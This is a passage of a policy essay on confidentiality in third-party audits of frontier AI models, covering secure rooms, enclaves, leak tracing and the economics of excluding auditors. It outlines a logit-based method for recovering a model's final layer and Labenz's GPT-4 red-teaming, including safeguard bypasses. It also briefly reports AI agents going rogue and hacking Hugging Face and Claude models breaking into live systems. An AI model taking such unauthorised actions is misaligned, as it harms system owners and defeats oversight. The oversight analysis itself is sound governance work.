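Even outputs that look harmless can reveal some of a model's weights. A model's final layer turns a short internal list, perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words. Every full set of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of weights, and an outsider who collects enough sets can work out how many columns there are and then largely what they contain. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers used this method to recover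 essentially the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. Hurel and colleagues cite the work as evidence that outsiders can steal part of a commercial model.

The developer therefore has to judge requests in combination, but an auditor may have a good reason for asking for both *x* and *y*. The expert determination described earlier would suit disputes over such requests, because the question is narrow and technical.

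Limiting how much data can leave is cruder and often more effective. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) combines an interface that exposes analytical signals, but not the raw weights, with a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. If the exit passes at most 10 megabytes a day, extracting the whole model would take 74,400 days, or about 200 years. Volume limits therefore protect weights very well, but they hardly protect ideas, since a training method described in two sentences would fit within the first day's limit.

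### Supervised rooms and issued laptops

A developer that has not built such an interface can invite the auditor to its premises. She leaves her phone at the door and works on an isolated computer, and staff check her notes before she takes them out. Lawyers who inspect source code in lawsuits work under similar rules. The auditor can examine anything, including the weights, but cannot photograph the screen. Every visit requires travel and staff time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and less bureaucracy.

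Britain has run a room like this for telecoms equipment. From 2010, engineers with government security clearance examined Huawei's products and source code at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could not be confident that British networks were running the code the engineers had inspected. A visiting AI auditor has the same problem, since the model on the isolated computer may differ from the one that customers use.

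For longer engagements, the developer can lend the auditor a laptop that runs only approved programs, blocks copying to other devices and records which files she opens. This suits people who work inside a company for weeks, as in the embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic whose findings METR used in its pilot report. A laptop's controls are easier to get around than a room's, because she can photograph the screen at home.

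Monitoring also lets the developer read the auditor's drafts and her messages to its staff. Employees who fear being fired for talking to outside evaluators will not write candidly to an auditor whose laptop their employer monitors. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to read protected material on the monitored laptop and use her own device for interviews and for notes that contain no protected detail.

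### Secure enclaves

The developer owns the interfaces, rooms and laptops, so they protect its secrets from the auditor but do little to protect hers. A secure enclave can protect both parties' secrets. It is a computing environment whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the company operating the machine should not be able to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work.

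The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Before sending anything secret, a user checks what software is running, a step called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a random number from the user, so that nobody can pass off an old signed list as a new one. The user then compares the hashes with those of the software she expects. Attestation works best when the software is public and always compiles to an identical file. Otherwise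 the user learns only that some fixed program is running, not which one.

For an audit, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Each side needs to know first that the other's code will not send its data out, which is hard to check when the code is secret. Trask and colleagues let each side redact the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. One such function might add two grids of numbers, which is not a trade secret.

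Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that it will not collude with the company running the computers. Trask and colleagues overstate the protection when they add that an operator could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves using a probe, costing under $1,000, fitted between processor and memory. Chip makers generally do not promise to prevent attacks by someone with physical control of the machine. An auditor who wants protection from a developer should therefore prefer an enclave in a data centre that the developer does not own.

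### Trials with real organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small test. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on one type of Nvidia chip in Microsoft's cloud.

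The trial described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the computation took the other 27 minutes or so. At that rate, an evaluator who wanted to try 20 variations in a day would need nine hours for preparation and approval, though repeat approvals would presumably go faster. The trial measured how hard it is for two organisations to agree. As OpenMined acknowledges, it used only public material, so it did not test whether an enclave could keep a valuable secret.

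Two years later, in August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests that involved real secrets. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary. AVERI tested it with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, which the industry consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

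The weights had better protection than the questions. The model relied on some of Google's proprietary code, which the engineers judged too hard to replace for this project, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of that code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud, so an evaluator who suspected Google of reading the questions would have had to rely partly on Google for evidence that it had not. Even so, Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read them, whereas with an ordinary interface the questions arrive on its servers as plain text.

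Both trials ran small models, but the largest models need many chips working together. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a larger test on their company's enclave platform. The test used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight chips, with software that reads activations. The enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use.

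Reading the model's internals slowed the job more than the enclave did. In one set of timings, a job outside an enclave took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the activation-reading software. With the software running inside an enclave, it took 2.168 seconds. The software makes the processor send instructions to the graphics chip one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could remove some of the delay. An auditor can probably accept a job that takes about five times as long, since the developer's risk of losing the weights has been a much bigger obstacle than the price of computing.

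Enclaves might also solve the problem that the Huawei engineers faced. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tested on Llama 3.1, that lets users verify that the model they are using passed the audit. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place so far.

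### An automated auditor inside the enclave

A program acting as auditor can read a developer's documents and then be deleted along with everything it learned. Researchers have proposed running an openly available language model inside an enclave for this purpose. The developer and the human auditor sign a plan that lists the inputs, every instruction to the model and the permitted output. The developer then supplies its confidential records, and the enclave returns the permitted output, which can be as short as yes or no.

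A weekly yes-or-no question such as "Did you use customers' private messages in training this week?" would release at most 52 bits a year, about as much information as seven typed characters. That limit holds even if the model inside misbehaves. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify a secret number among a million possibilities, so the developer would have to review the questions as a series.

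The developer can also cheat by planting wording in the records that makes the model give the answer it wants. Because anyone can download the model, the developer's staff could test different wordings in advance until they found one that worked. One proposed remedy is an appeal inside the enclave, where a developer that disputes a finding must supply further evidence. A public log would record failed attempts, so a developer searching for a loophole would leave a long record of them.

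A working prototype exists, but it runs only example plans. The scheme would also still need a person to visit the company occasionally to find out which questions are worth asking and check that the enclave receives the real records. Those visits would expose fewer secrets than a continuous human audit, but the visitor would still learn some.

### RUSI's ratings

A developer choosing among these controls has to know which kinds of access call for the strictest ones. The most detailed guide is the matrix that Hurel and colleagues built for RUSI through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants included people from frontier developers and evaluation organisations, and they and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The matrix covers outside companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators. Its ratings for three kinds of access are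 as follows.

| Danger | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of the process | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
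| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the work | Medium | Not rated | High |

A rating of "high" means that the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would be much harder without it, not that the harm is likely. Reading internals rates high for accidental exposure because someone could leave a weights file in badly configured storage. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and plan to revise them as evidence arrives. Google supported the study and decides who may test its own models, which is a reason for some caution, although the paper argues against blanket restrictions.

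The ratings still help with design. Reading a model's files is most dangerous when the files can leave, so a secure room or enclave removes most of that risk. Changing a model is most dangerous when the altered version reaches users or the access continues unnoticed. A developer can remove much of the danger of tampering by giving the auditor a disposable copy to fine-tune in a sealed environment, then deleting it. Querying, the access developers offer most freely, is rated as a high risk for bypassing safeguards, and neither a room nor an enclave prevents an auditor from remembering a method that worked.

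Hurel and colleagues also list controls for each danger and say who is responsible for each control. They assign every technical control to the developer and make most of the procedural ones joint. That division suits a model on the developer's servers, but it suits test transcripts less well because they often end up on the auditor's servers.

### What METR does on its own side

METR has published the fullest description of an evaluator's own controls, accurate as of 17 February 2026. The measures described earlier (six secrecy levels, animal codenames, practice interviews and a log of slips) mostly guard against mistakes in conversation. METR also builds the same rules into its software. Documents and chat channels carry their secrecy level as a prefix, so staff do not have to remember it, and nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for that purpose.

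METR separates its sensitive projects so that only the researchers evaluating a particular model can query it or read its answers. For each evaluation, it also makes a copy of its testing code that only that team can open. Someone who broke into one researcher's account could therefore reach at most one project.

METR staff log in with cryptographic security keys, which are much harder to phish than passwords, and most services accept only approved devices. METR's computers run only approved programs. A central system collects activity logs, looks for unusual access, and escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. METR also does background and reference checks before hiring.

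This is METR's own account, and the checks on how well the controls work in practice are not public. The controls also cost more than a doctoral student can afford. If developers required them of every auditor, only a handful of well-funded auditors could take part. A developer that provides the room or the enclave can admit people who have no security team.

Some of the rules also limit what METR's staff can say. They may comment on a developer only from public information, and outside official communications they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The rule makes sense because a listener could infer from such a comparison what METR had seen. But it also prevents some of the best-informed people in the field from contributing freely to public debate about which companies are ahead.

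### Tracing a leak

When a confidential document leaks, access records narrow the list of suspects. Suppose 40 employees and three auditors opened a risk assessment, and a newspaper quotes a paragraph that appeared only in a late draft. If the log shows that six people opened that draft, investigators can rule out the other 37. Outsiders are easy to blame, so an honest auditor also has reason to want a good log.

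To go from six to one, the developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had one or two spaces between sentences, in a pattern unique to each person. Each gap has two possible values, so *n* gaps can distinguish 2ⁿ people, and six gaps would be enough for the 43 readers in the example. A long document can repeat the pattern many times, so even a short extract may identify its source. A developer can also mark model weights, by making tiny changes to each copy without noticeably affecting performance. Meta could have marked LLaMA this way, although a leaker who expected it could have obscured the marks with further small changes.

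Marks hidden in a document's spacing disappear when someone retypes the text. Differences in wording survive retyping and photographs, but not paraphrasing, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Two recipients who compare their copies can also find and remove the marks.

Marked copies cannot identify a leaker who passes on only a fact that many people know. A report that a model failed a sabotage test contains no wording from any copy, and people who never opened the document may have heard the result in a meeting. If all 43 readers are equally likely sources, each has about a 2% chance of being responsible. No fair employer or court would punish someone on that basis, so *p* in the deterrence condition is close to zero.

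A developer could trace leaks by planting a different fact in each auditor's copy, such as a launch date of 3 March in one and 10 March in another. Only incidental details can safely vary, because giving auditors false test results or security details would ruin the audit. METR's codenames could serve the same purpose by accident, since a press report about "playful-panda" would point to METR or someone it had talked to.

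### What people remember and what developers learn

No control can make an auditor forget what she has learned. If she reads about a new training method in a supervised room, she can explain it to a competitor years later, and no log will record the conversation. The only technical safeguard is to show her less. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only the access their test needs. A developer can often answer an auditor's question by running her program and returning a number, without showing her the underlying files.

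Showing auditors less makes problems harder to find, because auditors find them by connecting pieces of information. If one auditor knows how a model was trained and another knows how it behaves, both may miss a problem that someone who knew both would notice. When an auditor needs all the information, the developer has to rely on her judgment and on what she would lose by disclosing it.

The other limit is that every control that lets a developer watch an auditor also lets it see her tests, and the questions can end up in training data unintentionally. Xu and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of the 31 models they examined. Promises not to keep logs help, but an auditor cannot easily check whether developers honor them.

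Evaluators can hold questions in reserve, as MLCommons does, but the developer can see any question sent through an ordinary interface. Enclaves are the most promising answer because they hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the auditor. However, they also prevent the developer from reviewing auditors' queries for signs that someone is copying the model, a safeguard that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

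An approach similar to the automated auditor might avoid this problem. The enclave could encrypt its log with a key that never leaves the enclave, and a program that both sides had approved could search the log for signs of copying. The developer would learn only whether the program had found any, so the evaluator could keep using her questions.

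## Losing access, future work and reputation

Access controls cannot stop an auditor from disclosing a training method she remembers, but she may want the developer to invite her back. The developer can therefore use a sanction called exclusion, which it can impose without anyone else's help. It can end her access, decline to renew her engagement, or warn other developers about her.

A developer can also end an auditor's access as a remedy for breach of contract, but it may have to prove the breach if the auditor sues. Excluding the auditor from future work requires no breach. The developer can decline to renew because of a leak, a suspicion, an unwelcome report or a smaller budget, and it need not say which. It makes this decision itself, even when it believes the auditor has wronged it, whereas in professional discipline a neutral body hears the case before, for example, withdrawing a licence.

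Hurel and colleagues recommend expiry dates for evaluation accounts, but these dates make exclusion easier to hide. A developer can drop an auditor by letting its account expire, and outsiders cannot tell this penalty from a routine expiry.

### The value of being invited back

Let *R* be what an auditor earns from one developer each year, and let *δ* be the value of each year's earnings relative to the year before. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the work might end anyway. An auditor who loses all future work with the developer loses

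*V* = *δR* + *δ*²*R* + *δ*³*R* + … = *δR* / (1 − *δ*)

If the developer is certain to find out, the auditor keeps the secret as long as her one-off gain *G* is smaller than *V* (the repeated-dealing condition).

Suppose she does one basic audit a year for $450,000, the middle of the $300,000 to $600,000 range that Brundage and colleagues estimate, and *δ* is 0.8. Next year's audit is worth $360,000 to her today and the following one $288,000. All her future audits together are worth 0.8 × $450,000 / 0.2 = $1.8 million today.

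That figure is revenue, so it is an upper bound on what she would lose with this developer, because she would also stop paying for the staff and computing that the audits required. If she keeps 20% of the fee as profit, her loss is $360,000, which is less than a rival's offer of $500,000 for the training method. The developer may also never find out, and with the 30% chance of identification from the earlier example, her expected loss is only $108,000.

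Exclusion partly makes up for this because it needs almost no proof. The chance *q* that a sanction follows identification can be low for a lawsuit, but it is close to 1 for exclusion once the developer has made up its mind. The developer can even exclude auditors without identifying the leaker. In the earlier example of a risk assessment with 43 readers, it could drop all three outside auditors, even though there would be a 93% chance that all three were innocent if every reader was equally likely to have leaked it.

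The loss grows if the developer warns others, since an auditor with four similar clients could lose four times as much. Such warnings carry some legal risk, because a false accusation can lead to a defamation claim and an agreement among rival developers to shun an evaluator could breach antitrust law. Developers may also make an auditor more dependent on them without warning anyone. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with only one client would lose all her evaluation work if that client dropped her.

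METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so money does not explain its position. Developers give it access to models and free usage, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists 12 evaluations done in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026. If developers excluded METR, it would lose much of its ability to do its work, which may matter more to it than $1.8 million would to a commercial firm. It could still test models that anyone can download, as it did when it evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement.

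### When the threat is empty

An auditor who is leaving the field has no future audits to lose, so *V* is zero. If she is joining a rival developer, her future earnings depend on the rival, which may value what she knows. Exclusion also fails to deter someone who wants publicity more than access.

The threat also weakens when auditors doubt that good behaviour will preserve their access. If *δ* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because they expect the work to end, *V* for the same yearly audit falls from $1.8 million to $450,000. Evaluators had reason for such doubts in 2026, when Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for about a month after its Claude models broke into live systems. Testing resumed with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

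The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access that month without any reported leak. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Three weeks later the institute reportedly did not get access to new models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Politico's sources, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, said the White House had asked the companies to have US authorities test the models first. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published. An evaluator that can lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct has less to gain from a clean record.

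Exclusion also works only against people who deal with the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos, a then-unreleased model that it had restricted to about 40 firms. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's finding that the group had partly relied on the access of one member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic could stop using the contractor, and the contractor could dismiss the worker, but Anthropic had no relationship with the rest of the group to end.

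### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, has given the fullest first-hand account of exclusion from AI testing. His company, Waymark, was an early OpenAI customer. OpenAI gave him a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022, before the public knew of the model. He asked to join its safety review and became one of about 30 outside red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model in order to find it. By his account in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he worked on the review unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

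The early version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested did whatever users asked. When he played the part of an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, but it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the company did not have it under control and the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, OpenAI would not tell him.

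He then discussed the model with a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested approaching OpenAI's board. The director he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, a fellow red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The company called him to an online meeting and removed him from the project because he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI staff told her not to trust him. She wrote back to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

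OpenAI ended Labenz's access and also damaged his reputation with the one person who could act on his warning. Its stated reason may have been accurate, since Labenz had described an unannounced model's abilities to friends outside the company, which a normal confidentiality duty would forbid. But he had also spoken to a director, and it is hard to call that a leak when the director's job was to oversee the company. Because OpenAI decided alone, nobody had to consider the two disclosures separately, and the penalty for telling friends also cut short his discussion with the director.

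Labenz kept quiet for about a year because, he wrote, he did not want to publicise criminal uses of the model and feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI. One thing he withheld was that his original prompt for spear-phishing (tricking a chosen victim with a tailored message) had worked on every version of GPT-4 until the newest. He told the story only in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he thought the relationship was no longer at risk. He still had reasons to please OpenAI after losing his place among the red-teamers, because he had other dealings with the company. This is his own account, but he had little reason to invent his reluctance to speak.

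### The Sora testers

OpenAI had given hundreds of artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, so that they could test it and suggest improvements. On 26 November 2024 a group of them made their access public in protest on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with a letter to OpenAI's "corporate AI overlords", as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. About 20 testers took part, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. They complained that OpenAI was using them as unpaid testers and for "art washing", meaning publicity to persuade people that Sora was good for artists.

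OpenAI removed access for every artist in the programme after three hours, Quartz reported. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

Closing the accounts ended the leak because the protesters had shared a way of using the model on OpenAI's computers, not a copy of it. Meta could do nothing comparable once LLaMA's weights were on BitTorrent.

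The threat of exclusion had already failed to deter the testers, who were unpaid and were publicly rejecting the role that OpenAI could take from them. Their protest got worldwide coverage, and their letter drew more than 600 signatures, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). Early access was also about to lose its value, since OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December.

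Most of the people who lost access had leaked nothing. Excluding a whole group can encourage testers to watch one another, as Labenz's colleague did, and in an emergency a developer may not know whose account to close. But a tester who expects to lose access whenever someone else leaks has less to gain from being discreet herself.

### Leakers and critics

The main objection to exclusion is that it threatens critics in the same way as leakers. If a harsh but permitted finding raised the chance of non-renewal by 10 percentage points, the auditor in the earlier example would expect to lose 0.1 × $1.8 million = $180,000 in revenue, or $36,000 in profit. Clearer contract wording greatly reduced the cost of candour under a contractual penalty, but it does not help here because the developer can drop her without a breach.

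In its post on the pilot, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with developers had shaped the whole exercise, including the companies' option to withdraw silently and its own reluctance to contest redactions. METR still stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

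Even investigators with no interest in their own future work could feel this pressure, because a blunt report might make developers less willing to admit anyone. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigated at OpenAI after autonomous agents running on its models went rogue and set off a hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters, they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after the company's comments. They said nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except the confidential information that OpenAI redacted, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement.

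Developers can also keep out a likely critic before an audit starts. In several of the assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026, the company approves each member of the assessor's team and may choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator who wants to stay on such teams has to be acceptable to OpenAI as well as to her employer.

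The hope of future work can bias a report as much as the fear of exclusion. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is assessing. He writes a favourable report because he is afraid of losing both the job and any later evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing current findings. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, which would help with the job offer but not with the wish to be invited back.

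Criticism does not always lead to exclusion, though. METR published its warning about rogue deployments in May and its Hugging Face findings in August, and OpenAI still chose it as an assessor in November. Dropping such a well-known evaluator would make news, and the companies in the Accord need credible auditors. A doctoral student does not have this protection. It is also unclear what METR would have written if it had not needed to be invited back.

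Changing how evaluators are paid would remove only part of their dependence on developers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no developer pays its own assessor. But METR already takes no money from the companies it evaluates, and it still depends on them for access.

### Grounds, notice and mediation

The simplest reform is to make the developer give a specific written reason for ending an evaluator's access. "Talking to people outside" could describe either a leak or a conversation with a director, whereas a notice naming the information, the recipient and the clause would have let Labenz answer. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls on companies not to retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods, for what they discover or for unflattering conclusions. It also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication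 with company boards, which would have made Labenz's approach to the director an ordinary part of the job.

OpenAI has accepted a similar limit on redactions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its agreement with Apollo Research lets it ask to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something OpenAI's own staff said in interviews. A contract could extend the rule to early termination, but extending it to renewal would be much harder, because a developer can always claim it wanted a different specialist.

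Advance notice would give the auditor time to reply, but a developer cannot leave a leaking account open for two weeks. The contract can therefore treat suspension separately from exclusion, allowing the developer to close an account at once but requiring it to restore the account or give its reasons within, say, five working days. Even a short suspension can ruin a test that lasts only a month before a model's release, so the contract should add any lost days to the end of the test.

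Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation. The mediator would sign the same NDA and hear each side privately, which matters when a developer suspects a leak but does not want to reveal how it traces leaks. She could also suggest something milder than dropping the auditor, such as replacing one member of the team or moving the work to a supervised room. Mediation would help most when both sides want to continue but have lost trust over something specific.

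Mediation would help least against a developer that wants to be rid of a critic, since a mediator cannot order the developer to restore access. Publicity could add some pressure. The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that the public version should record any material disagreement between a company and its evaluator about what to publish. Mediators could do the same for access by publishing one sentence on whether the developer had given a reason related to confidentiality, so that readers could judge a refusal for themselves.

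### Safe harbours for researchers

Many researchers who test AI models have no contract to renew, but they use ordinary accounts, which the developer can close. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, for example by banning attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Normal Tech's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* adds that researchers often had no formal way to appeal against a suspension. The fear of losing an account could be enough to deter a researcher from testing a model, because she might need the account for other work.

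More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in March 2024. Under a safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers and not to close their accounts. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, according to the journalist Lucas Mearian, but some other companies had already suspended researchers. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that independent evaluators still lacked legal protection. Many did not report the flaws they found, or told only one developer when several had the same problem.

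An agreed reporting channel would help developers tell researchers from leakers. If a researcher reported a flaw to every affected company through that channel and published only what the rules allowed, she could point to that record when a developer accused her of bad faith. The developer could also keep its promise more easily, because it would not have to guess her motives.

Safe harbours protect much less when access is at the developer's discretion. A developer can keep its promise to leave a researcher's account open and still never invite her to test an unreleased model or see anything confidential. The promise also should not protect an auditor who discloses secrets she received under an NDA.

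### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The threat of exclusion would deter critics much less if developers did not choose their auditors. So far, the law is moving towards requiring audits, but not towards assigning auditors. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Steady demand for audits should make an auditor's good record more valuable, but developers that commission their own audits can still replace auditors they dislike.

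A regulator could assign auditors instead. The developer would need a right to object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, as parties to a lawsuit can object to the other side's expert, but it could not reject one because of her last report. The regulator would then have the power to exclude auditors, and may have its own reasons to use it. The British institute reportedly lost access at the White House's request, which suggests that governments can also shut out evaluators for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

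Fixed terms offer a middle course. Suppose that a developer must keep an auditor for three yearly audits, may dismiss her early only for a proven leak, and cannot reappoint her. With the earlier figures, the future revenue at stake would be:

| Arrangement | Lost after a proven leak | Lost after harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal at the developer's choice | $1.8 million | Up to $1.8 million |
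| Fixed term, during year 1 | $648,000 | Nothing |
| Fixed term, during year 2 | $360,000 | Nothing |
| Fixed term, during year 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The fixed term frees the auditor to criticise, but it weakens the deterrent against leaks from the start and removes it in the final year, when she knows the most. The developer could hold back part of the last fee for a year. Any stronger deterrent would have to come from someone whose approval she still needs after the audit ends, such as a body that can withdraw her licence.

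## Licences and professional discipline

An accountant who leaks a client's figures can lose the right to audit anyone. An AI developer can only stop hiring an auditor and perhaps warn its competitors about her. A licensing body's decision applies to the whole market and still matters to her after the audit has ended.

A professional body admits people who meet its standards, usually after an exam, a background check or proof of experience. Members take on a duty of confidentiality, so clients do not have to negotiate one. When a client, a colleague or another regulator complains about a member, the body investigates and hears her side. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel her. The client does not have to prove how much it lost, which is often the hardest part of a claim for damages.

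Most professional discipline needs no court, because members accept the licensing body's authority when they join. The body can demand a member's papers, for example, and expel her if she refuses. It needs a court if she appeals, if she has left the profession and will not pay a fine, or if someone works without a licence that the law requires. A licensing body cannot imprison anyone or order a newspaper to return a document. It has to persuade prosecutors to bring a criminal charge, and it has no authority over a rival company that received a secret from an auditor.

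### What expulsion takes away

How much a member fears expulsion depends on whether she can go on working without the body's approval.

| Status | Example | What an expelled auditor loses | Can she keep auditing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence required by law | A US state's accountancy licence | The right to do the licensed work | No |
| Voluntary accreditation | Recognition as a certifier of security standards | A credential that some customers demand | Yes, for customers who do not demand it |
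| Membership of a forum | The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1 | A seat and a say in future standards | Yes |

Accreditation can become almost as powerful as a licence if important customers insist on it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make AI developers improve their security. They expected an industry-run certification scheme to give companies the weakest reasons to take part, and to set lenient requirements to avoid deterring them. They expected a scheme required for federal contracts to work better, and a law to work best but cost the industry most. Although the study was about developers, a voluntary body for auditors would have the same problem. If it expelled a well-known evaluator, the body might lose more standing than the evaluator did.

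### Financial auditors

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US association, forbids members in public practice from disclosing confidential client information without the client's specific consent. Members may still obey a valid subpoena, comply with the law, give evidence to a disciplinary body and let other accountants review their work. The state boards that issue accountancy licences have similar rules. California's rule also lets accountants defend themselves in a case brought by a client, answer an official inquiry from a regulator and consult another licensed accountant.

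These exceptions settle several points that an AI evaluator has to negotiate in each contract, such as whether she may ask a colleague outside her firm for advice. But they do not let an accountant warn the public. Congress separately requires an auditor of a public company who finds a serious illegal act that management does nothing about to report it to the company's board. The company then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC. An AI evaluator who discovers a serious danger has no comparable duty to report it, and unless a law has been broken she may not even have permission.

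Different bodies punish accountants for different breaches. State boards can take away an accountant's licence, and the AICPA can expel her. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can fine, suspend or bar firms and individuals who break its rules on auditing public companies. Those sanctioned can appeal to the SEC, which normally puts the sanction on hold, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can also bar accountants itself.

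Scott London, who ran KPMG's audit practice in Los Angeles, broke the confidentiality rule from 2010 by telling a golfing friend about the unpublished results of KPMG's clients. The friend made more than $1 million by trading on them and gave London cash, a Rolex watch and other gifts. In 2013 KPMG dismissed him, resigned as auditor of the shoe company Skechers and the supplement seller Herbalife, and withdrew its opinions on their accounts. The SEC barred him, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

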